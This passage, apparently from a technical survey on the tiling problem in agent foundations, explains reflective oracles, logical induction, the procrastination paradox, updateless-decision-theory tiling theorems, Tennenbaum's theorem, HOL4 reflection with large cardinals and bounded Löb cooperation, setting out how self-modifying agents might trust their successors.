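Her construction adapts Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. It starts with a collection of possible worlds, each with a probability measure over the worlds. It then settles sentences in stages, beginning with ordinary ones. Once enough of these are settled, it settles claims about their probabilities, then claims about the probabilities of those claims, and so on until nothing new can be settled. A sentence such as "the probability of this sentence is less than 1/2" may never be settled, in which case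 the construction implies only that its probability is at least 0 and at most 1.

Campbell-Moore shows that if the measures over worlds are countably additive, the probabilities satisfy a suitable version of the Gaifman condition. Her construction also preserves a form of self-knowledge. If it is true that φ has probability at least 0.7, then that claim has probability 1. The condition "it is true that" prevents a contradiction by excluding claims that the construction never settles. Her axioms for this semantics are complete only with a rule that infers "φ(x) for every x" from all the instances φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), .... No program can apply this rule in general, since it has infinitely many premises.

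If the construction begins with no assumptions about the agents in the button problem, it never settles whether a later agent presses. Each agent can establish only that the probability of a later press lies between 0 and 1, so an agent that waits only if the lower end of this range meets its requirement will press. But for the same reason, it could not rely on a successor that follows the same rule, even when doing so would be safe.

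## Later designs: reflective oracles, logical induction and expected-utility agents

Christiano's logic avoids contradiction by letting a probability assignment be wrong about its own values by an infinitesimal amount. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano replaced the infinitesimal error with a coin toss. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs, not sentences, so its definition does not involve models of arithmetic.

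### Random answers in place of infinitesimals

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that know each other's source code. If each runs the other to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. A halting oracle would not help, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, and players that use an oracle are not ordinary programs.

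A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. A query consists of a program M and a rational number p, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability above p. For any M that is certain to halt and return 0 or 1, the oracle must follow these rules:

- If M returns 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M returns 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers no.
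- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

Let M be a program that queries the oracle about M itself, with p = 0.3, and returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If M returned 1 with probability above 0.3, the oracle would always answer yes, so M would always return 0. If the probability were below 0.3, the oracle would always answer no, so M would always return 1. M must therefore return 1 with probability exactly 0.3, so the oracle answers no 30% of the time. M is the counterpart of the sentence W in Christiano's logic, but here the probabilities are all ordinary real numbers.

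The existence proof again uses the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, here to find oracle answers and program output probabilities that agree with each other. No ordinary program can calculate these answers, just as none can calculate a coherent assignment. But *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) restates a 2016 theorem that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate them through guesses that eventually settle.

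Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes how reflective oracles can be used for prediction. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by combining the forecasts of all programs, giving shorter programs more weight. The combined predictor is normally harder to compute than any of the programs it combines. With a reflective oracle, it belongs to the same class as its hypotheses, so it can consider hypotheses that refer to its forecasts.

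An agent can use the oracle in the same way to compare actions whose results depend on other agents with the same oracle. This produces the Nash equilibria mentioned earlier. A successor is another program in the environment, so a parent can work out the expected utility of building it without proving that any theory is sound.

Löb's theorem does not prevent a parent agent with a reflective oracle from trusting its successor, but the parent's trust depends on foreseeing what the successor will do. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, calls this ability a sort of "prophecy" and concludes that tiling results based on reflective oracles would not satisfy the Vingean principle that a parent should not have to predict its successor's actions.

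### Oracle agents that never press the button

Reflective oracles are also subject to the procrastination paradox. Let Bᵢ be a program that should return 1 if agent i or any later agent presses the button. Running the agents one after another could take forever, so Bᵢ uses the oracle to sample its output. The probability that Bᵢ returns 1 equals the probability that agent i presses or Bᵢ₊₁ returns 1. Agent i must press if Bᵢ₊₁ returns 1 with probability below 1. If that probability is 1, agent i may press or wait, depending on the oracle's answer.

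1. Suppose that Bᵢ returns 1 with probability below 1.
2. Bᵢ₊₁ cannot have a higher probability of returning 1 than Bᵢ, so its probability is also below 1.
3. Agent i therefore presses, and Bᵢ returns 1 with probability 1. This contradicts step 1.
4. So every Bᵢ returns 1 with probability 1. The oracle may then answer in a way that makes every agent wait.

If every agent waits, the definition of Bᵢ requires only that Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ return 1 with equal probability. They do, so the answers are all consistent even though nobody presses the button.

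This rule allows the agents to procrastinate but does not force them to. If the oracle answers differently at the threshold, they all press the button. If we give the agents the rising requirements used earlier for Christiano's logic, much the same argument shows that every agent waits, whichever reflective oracle they use.

In the models of Herreshoff's chain, some agent presses at a nonstandard time, but the oracle agents all act at ordinary steps. Their mistake comes instead from the missing base case, because each Bᵢ takes its value from the next one and none of them has to find an actual press.

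A simple search program shows the same thing. It runs the agents in turn and returns 1 when one of them presses, so if nobody presses, it never halts. The usual extension of the definition to programs that may not halt lets the oracle divide the probability of not halting between 0 and 1 in any way, so it may treat the endless search as certain to return 1. The oracle can make an endless search appear to halt, as a nonstandard model can, but without nonstandard numbers. Removing those numbers from a design is therefore not enough to prevent procrastination. Fallenstein suggested restricting the agents to utility functions, such as discounted ones, for which very late actions hardly matter.

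### A market in mathematical claims

A reflective oracle is more powerful than any program. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues instead looked for good probabilities that a program could calculate. Their algorithm, a logical inductor, assigns a probability to each sentence at every time step and improves these probabilities the longer it runs.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A separate process releases theorems over time. For example, by day n it might have released every theorem that PA can prove in at most n characters. A trader is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell. It must produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, and the strategy must be a continuous function of the prices so far.

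A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems released so far. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all such labellings, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

The continuity requirement lets the market price self-referential sentences. For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.3". A trader that always bought χₙ below 0.3 and sold it at 0.3 or above would trade at every price. If its trades instead vary continuously with the price, a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. The price of χₙ approaches 0.3 as n grows, so the infinitesimal error of a reflective assignment is replaced by an ordinary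 error that shrinks with time. On any particular day the price is a rational number that the algorithm computes, and PA can prove or disprove χₙ by carrying out that computation.

### What the self-trust theorem promises

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. Take a sequence of sentences φₙ, probabilities pₙ and positive margins δₙ, all efficiently computable, and let f(n) be a day after day n. (The function f must be computable in time polynomial in f(n).) Define a weight wₙ that depends on the price of φₙ on day f(n). It is 0 if that price is at most pₙ, it is 1 if the price is above pₙ + δₙ, and it rises in a straight line in between. Write Eₙ for the inductor's expectation on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem states that

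Eₙ(φₙ × wₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(wₙ),

except for a possible shortfall that tends to 0 as n grows.

If we ignore the margin and the shortfall, we can divide both sides by Eₙ(wₙ). When pₙ is 0.9, this means that the inductor's current confidence in φₙ is at least 90%, conditional on its later self being more than 90% sure of it. The inductor does not need to know what its later self will conclude, so it has the kind of trust that the Vingean principle requires. Löb's theorem does not apply because this trust is approximate and does not require proving a soundness schema.

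The theorem has limits that matter for an agent. If Eₙ(wₙ) also tends to 0, the shortfall can be larger than both sides, so the inequality gives no information about that unlikely case. The theorem covers only the later prices of the same market, and it concerns beliefs, not actions. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm does not make decisions.

### Undecidable sentences in the limit

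The probability that a logical inductor assigns to each sentence converges, and the limits form a coherent probability assignment for PA. If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its limiting probability is strictly between 0 and 1. PA neither proves nor refutes its own consistency, so the theory PA* ("PA is inconsistent") keeps a positive probability in the limit. All models of PA* are nonstandard, so a logical inductor never rules out nonstandard numbers.

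A logical inductor becomes certain, for each standard number, that the number does not code a contradiction in PA, but not that PA is consistent. Its limiting prices therefore violate the Gaifman condition. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that no computable method of refining beliefs can both satisfy this condition and be coherent in the limit. The violation matters little in practice for bounded questions. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, the inductor becomes nearly certain by day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than g(n) characters.

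The standard numbers have probability 0 in the limit, as in Christiano's logic, but for a different reason. Only one complete theory in the language of PA is true of the standard numbers. Suppose this theory had a positive probability m.

1. Choose finitely many true sentences whose conjunction σ has a limiting probability below 1.5m. This is possible because adding more truths brings the probability down towards m.
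2. For any true sentence φ, the probability of "σ and φ" is at least m. For any false φ, it is below 0.5m.
3. A program could therefore guess whether φ is true by checking each day whether the price of "σ and φ" is above some fixed rational number between 0.5m and m. From some day onwards, the guess would always be right.
4. Arithmetic can describe this program and the answer it settles on, so arithmetic could define its own truth. Tarski's theorem rules this out.

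A logical inductor for PA gives probability 0 to the complete truth about arithmetic, in the same sense that a fair coin gives probability 0 to each infinite sequence of heads and tails. This zero is much less worrying than the one in Christiano's logic, where a reflective assignment gives probability 1 to G ("P('G') < 1"), which is false of its actual values. The inductor becomes certain only of PA's theorems, so it never becomes certain of an arithmetical falsehood. It also gives positive probability to any finite list of true sentences and to any infinite list of truths that a program can produce.

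### Why trusting beliefs is easier than trusting actions

An agent also needs to trust what its later self will do. The pseudonymous researcher Diffractor presented a first theorem about this kind of trust in June 2018 and credited it to Sam Eisenstat. The agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step, using a logical inductor to estimate which has the higher expected utility. Utility is a continuous, computable function of the whole sequence of actions. Late actions have little effect on it, so utility is rescaled at each step to keep the current choice from becoming negligible.

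The theorem compares the agent with an efficient program that picks actions by its own rule. For any fixed number of steps, the agent eventually expects its own choices to do at least as well as the program's, with an error that tends to 0. The agent prefers its own next action because it always takes the one that looks better. It also prefers its own choice at the step after that, because its present estimate of utility matches what it expects its later estimate to be, and its later self will again take the action that looks better.

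The proof assumes that the agent values "whatever I do next" about as highly as the particular action it will take, even in histories where something has altered its last few actions. An environment can violate this assumption by simulating the agent, punishing the action the agent chooses and rewarding the other one. The agent then expects a utility of 0 from "whatever I do next", but it values each particular action at 1/2 because it cannot predict which one it will choose.

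Diffractor described several further obstacles:

- The agent must be able to list the other program's actions in advance. The theorem therefore does not cover a program that consults the inductor's future prices, or one whose choices take too long to simulate. These are the cases in which trust would be most useful.
- The inductor learns from what happens, so nothing corrects its mistakes about actions it never takes. Rewriting its own source code will often be such an action.
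- The number of steps cannot grow with time. Each additional step introduces another error, and although every error tends to 0, they may do so at very different speeds. Diffractor compared the agent to a swimmer whose island keeps receding. The swimmer may trust each stroke fairly well and still stay ashore, because reaching the island would take too many of them.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (Diffractor, August 2018) made the assumption about actions an explicit condition. If the agent will take action 4, then "I take an action" and "I take action 4" must have the same expected utility. A logical inductor probably satisfies this condition, since traders could profit from any lasting difference. Causal decision theory, which values an action by its effects alone, fails it in matching pennies against a reliable predictor. The agent expects to lose, but it rates each particular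 choice as an even bet because it holds the unknown prediction fixed. In 2024, Demski still described the logical-induction result as "limited".

### Expected utility without proofs of safety

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust in terms of decisions. An agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when it has the chance. The agents in the paper follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the response that the agent would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation it would face.

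An example shows why this suits the tiling problem. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Someone who has already seen heads gains nothing by paying, so under most decision theories, they should refuse. But before the toss, committing to pay is worth $45 on average, so an agent that expected to refuse would want to rewrite itself. A UDT agent already pays on heads, so it has no such reason to rewrite itself.

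UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, chooses responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. A short tiling theorem shows that if an agent's rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, it gains nothing by modifying itself, because any plan that includes self-modification has an equivalent that produces the same behaviour without it. But the agent has chosen all its responses in advance, so it has no later decisions to trust.

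UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which is more realistic but can go wrong. Suppose an agent must choose between a green and a red button on two occasions. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it chooses red now, and it would do better if it could rewrite itself to choose green. A tiling theorem has to exclude such failures of coordination. The main theorem does so with five assumptions about an action that forces the agent to give some response r in another situation s:

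- **Limited self-modification.** The action changes the response to one other situation only, and r is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** The action is worth the same as a harmless imitation of it, given that the agent would respond to s with r anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** Consider the best combination of an action now and a response to s. If the agent knows only that its response to s will come from this combination, it expects at least as much utility as if it knew the response itself.
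- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the response to s that looks best by itself is also part of the best combination.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it will choose whichever response has the highest expected utility, although it may not know which one that is.

The proof compares the self-modifying action with the best ordinary one.

1. By fairness, the self-modifying action is worth the same as its harmless imitation combined with response r.
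2. The best combination of an ordinary action and a response to s is worth at least as much.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent can replace the specific response in that combination with "whichever response belongs to the best combination", without lowering the expected utility.
4. By action coordination, it can replace this with "whichever response looks best by itself".
5. The agent already knows that it will respond in this way, so the condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action, which is therefore at least as good as the self-modifying one.

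The agent does not have to predict its response to s, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle at least in part. But step 3 requires the agent to know that whatever its later self judges best will be as good as any alternative. This requirement has the same role as the soundness schema had for a parent that relied on proofs. No theorem like Löb's rules out the belief, but Demski and colleagues assume it instead of deriving it. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call this almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

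The theorem does not involve arithmetic or require nonstandard numbers. Such numbers could still appear in a construction of the agent's beliefs, because the assumptions involve expectations about the agent's own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest Christiano's logic as a framework for these. In that logic, an agent knows its own probabilities only to within a margin, whereas two of the five assumptions require certainty about which response is exactly best. When two responses are equally good, an infinitesimal difference within the agent's beliefs could determine which one it treats as best. Nobody has shown that the assumptions hold in Christiano's logic.

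The conclusion also rules out only a strict preference for self-modification, so the agent may still be indifferent. An agent that does not prefer to modify itself can also have false beliefs. For example, if it is wrongly certain that the button will be pressed later, it assigns equal value to pressing the button, waiting and rewriting itself, so it could wait forever without wanting to change.

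Demski and colleagues would like to replace the idealised beliefs with a version of logical induction, but have only conjectures about how to do so. UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, but a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. The agent would also need probabilities for its own complete belief states, and a sentence listing all of today's prices is far longer than any the inductor has priced so far. An unpublished construction by Eisenstat addresses the length problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions on the prices would yield a tiling theorem.

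### Leaving the Löbian approach

A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* asked Demski how important the Löbian obstacle still was. Demski replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He considered it a mistake to demand a proof of safety for every action. He preferred to prove that the whole system has certain properties and keeps them under reasonable assumptions, and then to check what happens when those assumptions are slightly false. He still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

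The commenter accepted that probabilistic guarantees might be easier to get, but wondered whether researchers could avoid the problem by studying systems whose top-level learning algorithm never changes. Demski answered that researchers who don't understand the algorithm such a system has learned can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement.

His case against the Löbian designs is persuasive about their oddities, since UDT agents do not need to believe that set theory is inconsistent or reason about a number they can never know. But the 2025 theorem avoids these oddities partly because it assumes the trust that the older designs were meant to construct.

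Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust Project Update*, reports a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, that begins to weaken the assumptions. He considers it an incremental improvement. The first paper treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects were certain, whereas in the second any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines the assumption behind step 3. If the agent's expectation can fall short by ε, the rest of the proof still shows that a self-modifying action can look better than the best ordinary one by at most ε. For an agent that learns from repeated rewards, the average of this error over time tends to 0 under certain conditions. One set of conditions requires the agent's probabilities for its responses in different situations to be independent, and another approach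 requires it to keep exploring. This is a weak guarantee for self-modification, because the agent can still make large errors as long as they become rare, and one of them could lead to a change that it cannot undo.

Demski has since turned to trust between different reasoners. The MATS research programme's page *Abram Demski* describes his current project, which uses a model with two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress by AI. The project is about when one inductor should trust the other, a question the self-trust theorem does not settle.

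## What a program built on these theories would do

No program can calculate a reflective probability assignment, so nobody can build an agent that uses one exactly. A programmer could write either of the proof-based agents, however, in a few pages of code. Herreshoff's theories have only nonstandard models, and parametric trust relies on a number that the agent can never know, but a program can use a theory without calculating anything about the structures it describes.

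### Running a theory without a model

An agent that acts on proofs needs a way to generate candidate proofs and a program to check them. To run T–0, the first theory in Herreshoff's chain, the checker must recognise the trust axioms as well as PA's axioms, which it does by comparing symbols. It recognises the axioms of Tκ, the theory behind parametric trust, in the same way, treating κ as a letter without looking up its value. The program never tests whether an axiom is true, so T–0 and Tκ are as easy to run as PA.

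Models help people predict what the program will prove. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a first-order theory proves exactly the sentences that are true in all its models. The standard numbers are a model of PA but not of T–0, so an agent that uses PA never proves anything false about them, while an agent that uses T–0 might. The agent still runs on an ordinary computer for a standard number of steps, and every proof it finds has a standard length.

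Writing such a program is much easier than getting useful work out of it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives code for a simple proof search that tries every string in alphabetical order up to a length limit. With its alphabet of 100 printable characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 50 characters, and few interesting proofs are that short. Practical theorem provers use heuristics to choose what to try first. An agent that uses PA has the same difficulty, so nonstandard numbers are not the cause.

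### Tennenbaum's theorem

An agent cannot replace proof search with calculation inside a nonstandard model of PA, for example by storing a nonstandard value of κ and doing arithmetic with it. Tennenbaum's theorem of 1959 rules this out, because it states that the standard numbers are the only countable computable model of PA. As *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) explains, a model is computable if we can label its elements with ordinary numbers so that programs can carry out the arithmetical operations on the labels. *On Non-Standard Models of Peano Arithmetic and Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2013) shows that there are as many countable nonstandard models as there are real numbers, and the theorem excludes all of them.

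The proof finds an element of the model that encodes more information than any program can work out.

1. Some programs output 0 when run on their own code, and others output 1. No program that always halts can answer "yes" for all of the first group and "no" for all of the second. If one did, we could make it output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and its answer about itself would be wrong.
2. PA proves that for every n there is a number a that records what the first n programs have done after n steps. The i-th prime divides a if program i has output 0, and does not divide a otherwise. To get a, multiply the right primes together.
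3. In a nonstandard model, this also holds when n is nonstandard. Such an n exceeds every standard number of steps, so a single element a correctly records every program that outputs 0 or 1 at a standard step.
4. Suppose that a program could add elements of the model. To test whether a standard prime p divides a, it could try each element b and each remainder r from 0 to p − 1 until p copies of b, plus r, add up to a. PA proves that such a b and r exist, so the search ends.
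5. This program would separate the two groups in step 1, which no program can do. So no program can add elements of the model.

The same search works for multiplication if we replace a with 2 to the power a, and sums with products.

The theorem depends on PA's induction axioms. A program can easily add, multiply and compare expressions such as κ + 3 and 2κ² − κ, treating κ as larger than every standard number. But these expressions are not a model of PA. PA proves that every number is even or odd, and κ is neither, because no expression of this kind doubles to give κ or κ − 1. An agent can therefore manipulate κ as a symbol, but it cannot calculate in a full model of PA that contains κ.

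Tennenbaum's theorem also depends on which operations must be computable. Pakhomov (2022), in *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, constructed a theory that is definitionally equivalent to PA and has a computable nonstandard model. Two theories are definitionally equivalent when each can define the other's basic notions, and translating a notion into the other theory and back leaves it unchanged. The model's basic operations are computable, but addition and multiplication, which are defined from them, are not. Pakhomov also proved that no theory definitionally equivalent to true arithmetic has a computable nonstandard model.

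A program can still approximate some nonstandard models. Every consistent theory with mechanically checkable axioms has a model for which a program can guess whether each sentence is true, and each guess eventually settles on the right answer. But an agent that has to act by a deadline might act on a wrong guess.

None of this stops an agent that uses T–0 or Tκ from running, because the agent doesn't calculate in a model. An agent that uses Kosoy's variant of parametric trust can also run. In that variant, an oracle confirms that κ is above any standard number the agent asks about, and a program that always answers "yes" can serve as the oracle.

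### A bet on set theory

T–0 proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF. I assume here that ZF is consistent, so this is false. To see when this error harms the agent, suppose a dealer offers it contracts on a program that searches for such a contradiction by checking one number at each step. The agent buys a contract if it finds a T–0 proof that buying will leave it better off, and otherwise declines.

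The first contract costs 1 and pays 10 if the program finds a contradiction within a million steps. The agent can check all of those steps, and once it has proved that way that the contract pays nothing, it declines. It would not buy the contract before finishing the check either, because T–0 is consistent and so cannot prove that the contract will pay when a calculation shows that it will not.

The second contract is the same but has no deadline. T–0 proves that the program will eventually find a contradiction, so it proves that the agent will receive 10 in return for 1. The agent buys the contract, never receives the 10, and so loses 1.

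As far as observations go, the bet supports the defence that no physical situation would expose the agent's error without correcting it. After a million steps, or a billion, the agent correctly expects to be 1 poorer and to hold a contract that has not paid yet. It never sees anything that contradicts its theory, and the dealer could not prove to it at any point that the prize will never come.

But the agent loses its money at the start, whether or not anything later exposes the mistake. The dealer also doesn't need to show the agent the number it wrongly believes exists, because the contract only has to describe the search program, which takes about a page.

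The loss can be large, because the agent is certain that the prize will come and would pay 9.99 for the contract as readily as 1. If the dealer offers a new contract for 1 every day, after 1,000 days the agent will have spent 1,000 on contracts it values at 10,000. It also turns down free money, refusing 1 now in return for a promise to pay 10 when the program finds a contradiction. The same error can affect safety. An agent whose goal is for a door to be locked eventually could agree to leave it unlocked until the program finds a contradiction.

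A discount rate prevents the loss. If a payment loses 0.1% of its value for each step of delay, a prize of 10 is worth less than 1 from step 2,302 onwards, so the agent can justify declining after checking 2,302 numbers. The error in T–0 can mislead the agent only if its choice depends on something happening eventually, with no deadline and no discounting. Many ordinary contracts have deadlines, so an agent using T–0 might do well for a long time. But a parent that relies on some later agent to finish a job is making this kind of open-ended choice.

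Agents that use other designs would treat the contract without a deadline as follows.

| Design | Conclusion about the search | Does the agent buy? |
|---|---|---|
| T–0, from Herreshoff's chain | It will find a contradiction | Yes |
| PA plus "PA is inconsistent" | It will find a contradiction, since ZF proves everything that PA proves | Yes |
| S₀, which trusts its successor only about Π1 sentences | None | No |
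| Tκ, from parametric trust | None | No |
| A logical inductor for PA | In the limit, a probability strictly between 0 and 1 | If the probability is above 0.1 |

The entry for the logical inductor assumes an agent that maximises its expected winnings. No theorem guarantees that the probability will end up below 0.1, even after years of fruitless searching. So an agent can lose this bet without proving anything false.

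### Large cardinals in a theorem prover

Parametric trust is meant to ensure safety for κ steps, for any standard number κ. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a version of the idea in HOL4 to find out what it requires in real software. HOL4 is a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs people write in it. It uses higher-order logic (HOL), which can express statements about functions and sets as well as individual objects.

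The work used two copies of higher-order logic (HOL). Outer HOL is the logic that HOL4 runs, and inner HOL is a description of the same logic within outer HOL. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had already proved in outer HOL that everything inner HOL proves is true in all of inner HOL's models. They had also verified an implementation of the kernel, the small core of a theorem prover that checks each inference.

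That result alone did not let outer HOL use inner HOL's theorems, because "true in all models of inner HOL" is a claim about an abstract structure. To make this possible, Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script. Given a statement φ, the code constructs a model in which the inner version of φ means the same as the outer version. It then produces an instance of the soundness schema, a theorem that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ.

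By Gödel's second theorem, outer HOL needs an assumption that inner HOL lacks. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that we cannot reach from smaller sets, either by taking all the subsets of one or by combining fewer than that many of them. A set of this size has room for a model of inner HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that a weaker assumption would be enough.

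One example is an operating system that can replace itself but must never overwrite a certain file. It installs an update only after finding a proof that the update is safe. If updates can also change the replacement mechanism, the proof for one update has to rely on the proofs for later ones, so one use of the reflection theorem is not enough, and each use requires another inaccessible cardinal.

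Fallenstein and Kumar handle this by keeping count with a variable t, and they call the technique model polymorphism. LCA(t) states, roughly, that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. Safe(t, v) states that system v, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The operating system installs v only if it has an inner HOL proof of the following:

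for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v).

The argument that the initial system, v₀, is itself safe goes as follows.

1. The designers verify everything in v₀ except its replacement mechanism, which gives Safe(0, v₀).
2. Suppose that LCA(t + 1) holds and that v₀ installs an update v. It must have found the required proof about v.
3. The largest of the t + 1 cardinals provides a model of inner HOL in which LCA(t) is true. The theorem about v is true in this model, so Safe(t, v) holds.
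4. Every update that v₀ permits is therefore safe for t further updates, so v₀ is safe for t + 1.

The designers have now proved that for every t, LCA(t) implies Safe(t, v₀). v₀ requires the same kind of statement about its updates, so an update can keep the general replacement mechanism and justify it in the same way. Each use of trust uses up one cardinal, but the new version has one fewer update left to cover. Similarly, in Tκ, each use of trust lowers κ by one, but the new version has one fewer time step left to cover.

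The variable t is easier to understand than κ because it ranges over the natural numbers and each theorem covers all its values at once. But to conclude that the system is safe for 1,000 updates, the designers have to believe in 1,000 nested inaccessible cardinals. To cover any number of updates, Fallenstein and Kumar suggest assuming that a Mahlo cardinal exists. This is an inaccessible cardinal with as many inaccessible cardinals below it as it has members. They call this a much stronger assumption, though not an uncommon one in set theory.

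In the software, a large cardinal is a short formula in the "if" part of a theorem, so the computer uses almost no memory for it and never has to store the enormous sets themselves. But people have to believe the assumption. If there were only 50 nested inaccessible cardinals, the theorem would still be correct, but it would guarantee nothing about the system after 50 updates. The designers of Tκ have to believe much less, only that PA is true.

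### What the reviewers thought

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), one reason for the project was that few people had tried to model a verification system inside itself, and Fallenstein worried that researchers who worked only on theory would misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. The implementation did run into difficulties that the theory had not made obvious. The most important came from HOL's type variables, which can stand for any type. For instance, φ must not mention the type that contains the model of inner HOL. If it does, the software produces a useless theorem that assumes this type is smaller than itself. MIRI planned to build toy agents in HOL next.

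The funder Open Philanthropy collected one external and two internal reviews of the paper in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that supported arbitrarily deep towers of reflective reasoning in a general-purpose mechanised logic. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and that the implementation had taken less than a year of combined work.

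The same reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program and did not seem to have built the executable proof checker inside HOL that such a program would need. The operating system was therefore only an illustration. The project did produce the theorems that would justify relying on such a checker.

The internal reviewers focused on whether the work would help make AI safe, and both were doubtful. One thought the problem would probably not arise for a system that reasons with probabilities and judges its own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use. They still considered the paper a meaningful step forward and about as promising as other safety research. The other reviewer found the paper the most impressive of the MIRI papers they knew, but less promising than most safety research, because they expected future systems to reason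 mainly by heuristics.

The second internal reviewer also suggested an easier approach, in which designers add reflection axioms repeatedly, enough for any finite number of generations. This is the finite ladder T+3, T+2, T+1, T with a higher starting point. An agent can start at T+10¹⁰⁰ by writing the level into its axioms, which takes 333 binary digits. If it had replaced itself a billion times a second since the Big Bang, it would have used fewer than 10²⁷ of those levels. Designers who accept T do not have to assume any large cardinals.

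I think this answers the worry that the agent will run out of successors, but it does not let an agent approve an exact copy of itself or trust the proofs of another agent on the same level. The reviewer says MIRI knew about such solutions and did not find them fully satisfying. The more elaborate designs are worth the trouble only if you want more than a very long line of successors.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

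Real agents also have to stop searching at some point. Let □ₖφ mean that there is a proof of φ with at most k characters. PA can prove □ₖφ → φ for any particular k and φ. If such a proof exists, PA proves φ, and if not, PA can prove that there is none by checking every string of up to k characters. A limit of this kind might therefore seem to remove the Löbian obstacle.

This doesn't help a parent, because checking every string means repeating the child's whole search. With a limit of 50 characters, the parent would have to rule out more than 10¹⁰⁰ strings. The parent needs a short general argument that covers every k, and the same obstacle applies to that argument. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch 2016, published 2019) proves a version of Löb's theorem for limited resources.

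Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a computable limit that increases with k and grows faster than its logarithm. Suppose that a proof system S proves that, for every k above some k₁,

if p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p[k].

Then there is a number k₂ such that S proves p[k] for every k above k₂.

Critch used the theorem to show that agents can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Critch and his co-authors consider an agent called DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it finds a proof, of at most k characters, that the opponent will cooperate with it.

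Two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate with each other when k is large enough, even though each agent's choice depends on a proof about the other's, which makes both searches seem bound to fail. Let p[k] state that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy. If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, the agent finds it and cooperates, so p[k] is true. S can prove this for every k, so cooperation follows from the bounded theorem. Löb's theorem, which prevents a parent from trusting its child, here supplies the proof that the agents need. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the two agents would do, around 95% predicted defection.

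### Can anyone calculate the threshold?

The number k₂ is an ordinary number, and its size depends on the lengths of actual proofs. The proof that DUPOC cooperates has a general part, which is the same for every k, and a part that applies it to one particular k. The number of characters needed to write k is roughly proportional to its logarithm, so as k increases, the limit grows much faster than the proof. For example, suppose the general part takes a million characters and the rest takes 100 times the base-2 logarithm of k. The proof would then fit within the limit once k was above about 1,002,000.

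Critch and colleagues state their results only "for k large" and do not give the real figure. They illustrate the scale with another agent, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. With proofs limited to 10 characters, this agent cannot prove even that a program that always defects will defect. A limit of a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, is more than enough for that proof.

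To calculate the threshold, someone would have to choose a proof system and a way of coding its proofs, write out the general part in full, and count the characters. The count depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the system verifies it from within. Critch and colleagues assume that the length grows by at most a constant factor, which they don't specify. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces this assumption with a theorem that the length grows at most polynomially, and shows that this bound is enough for the result. However, k₂ is still unspecified.

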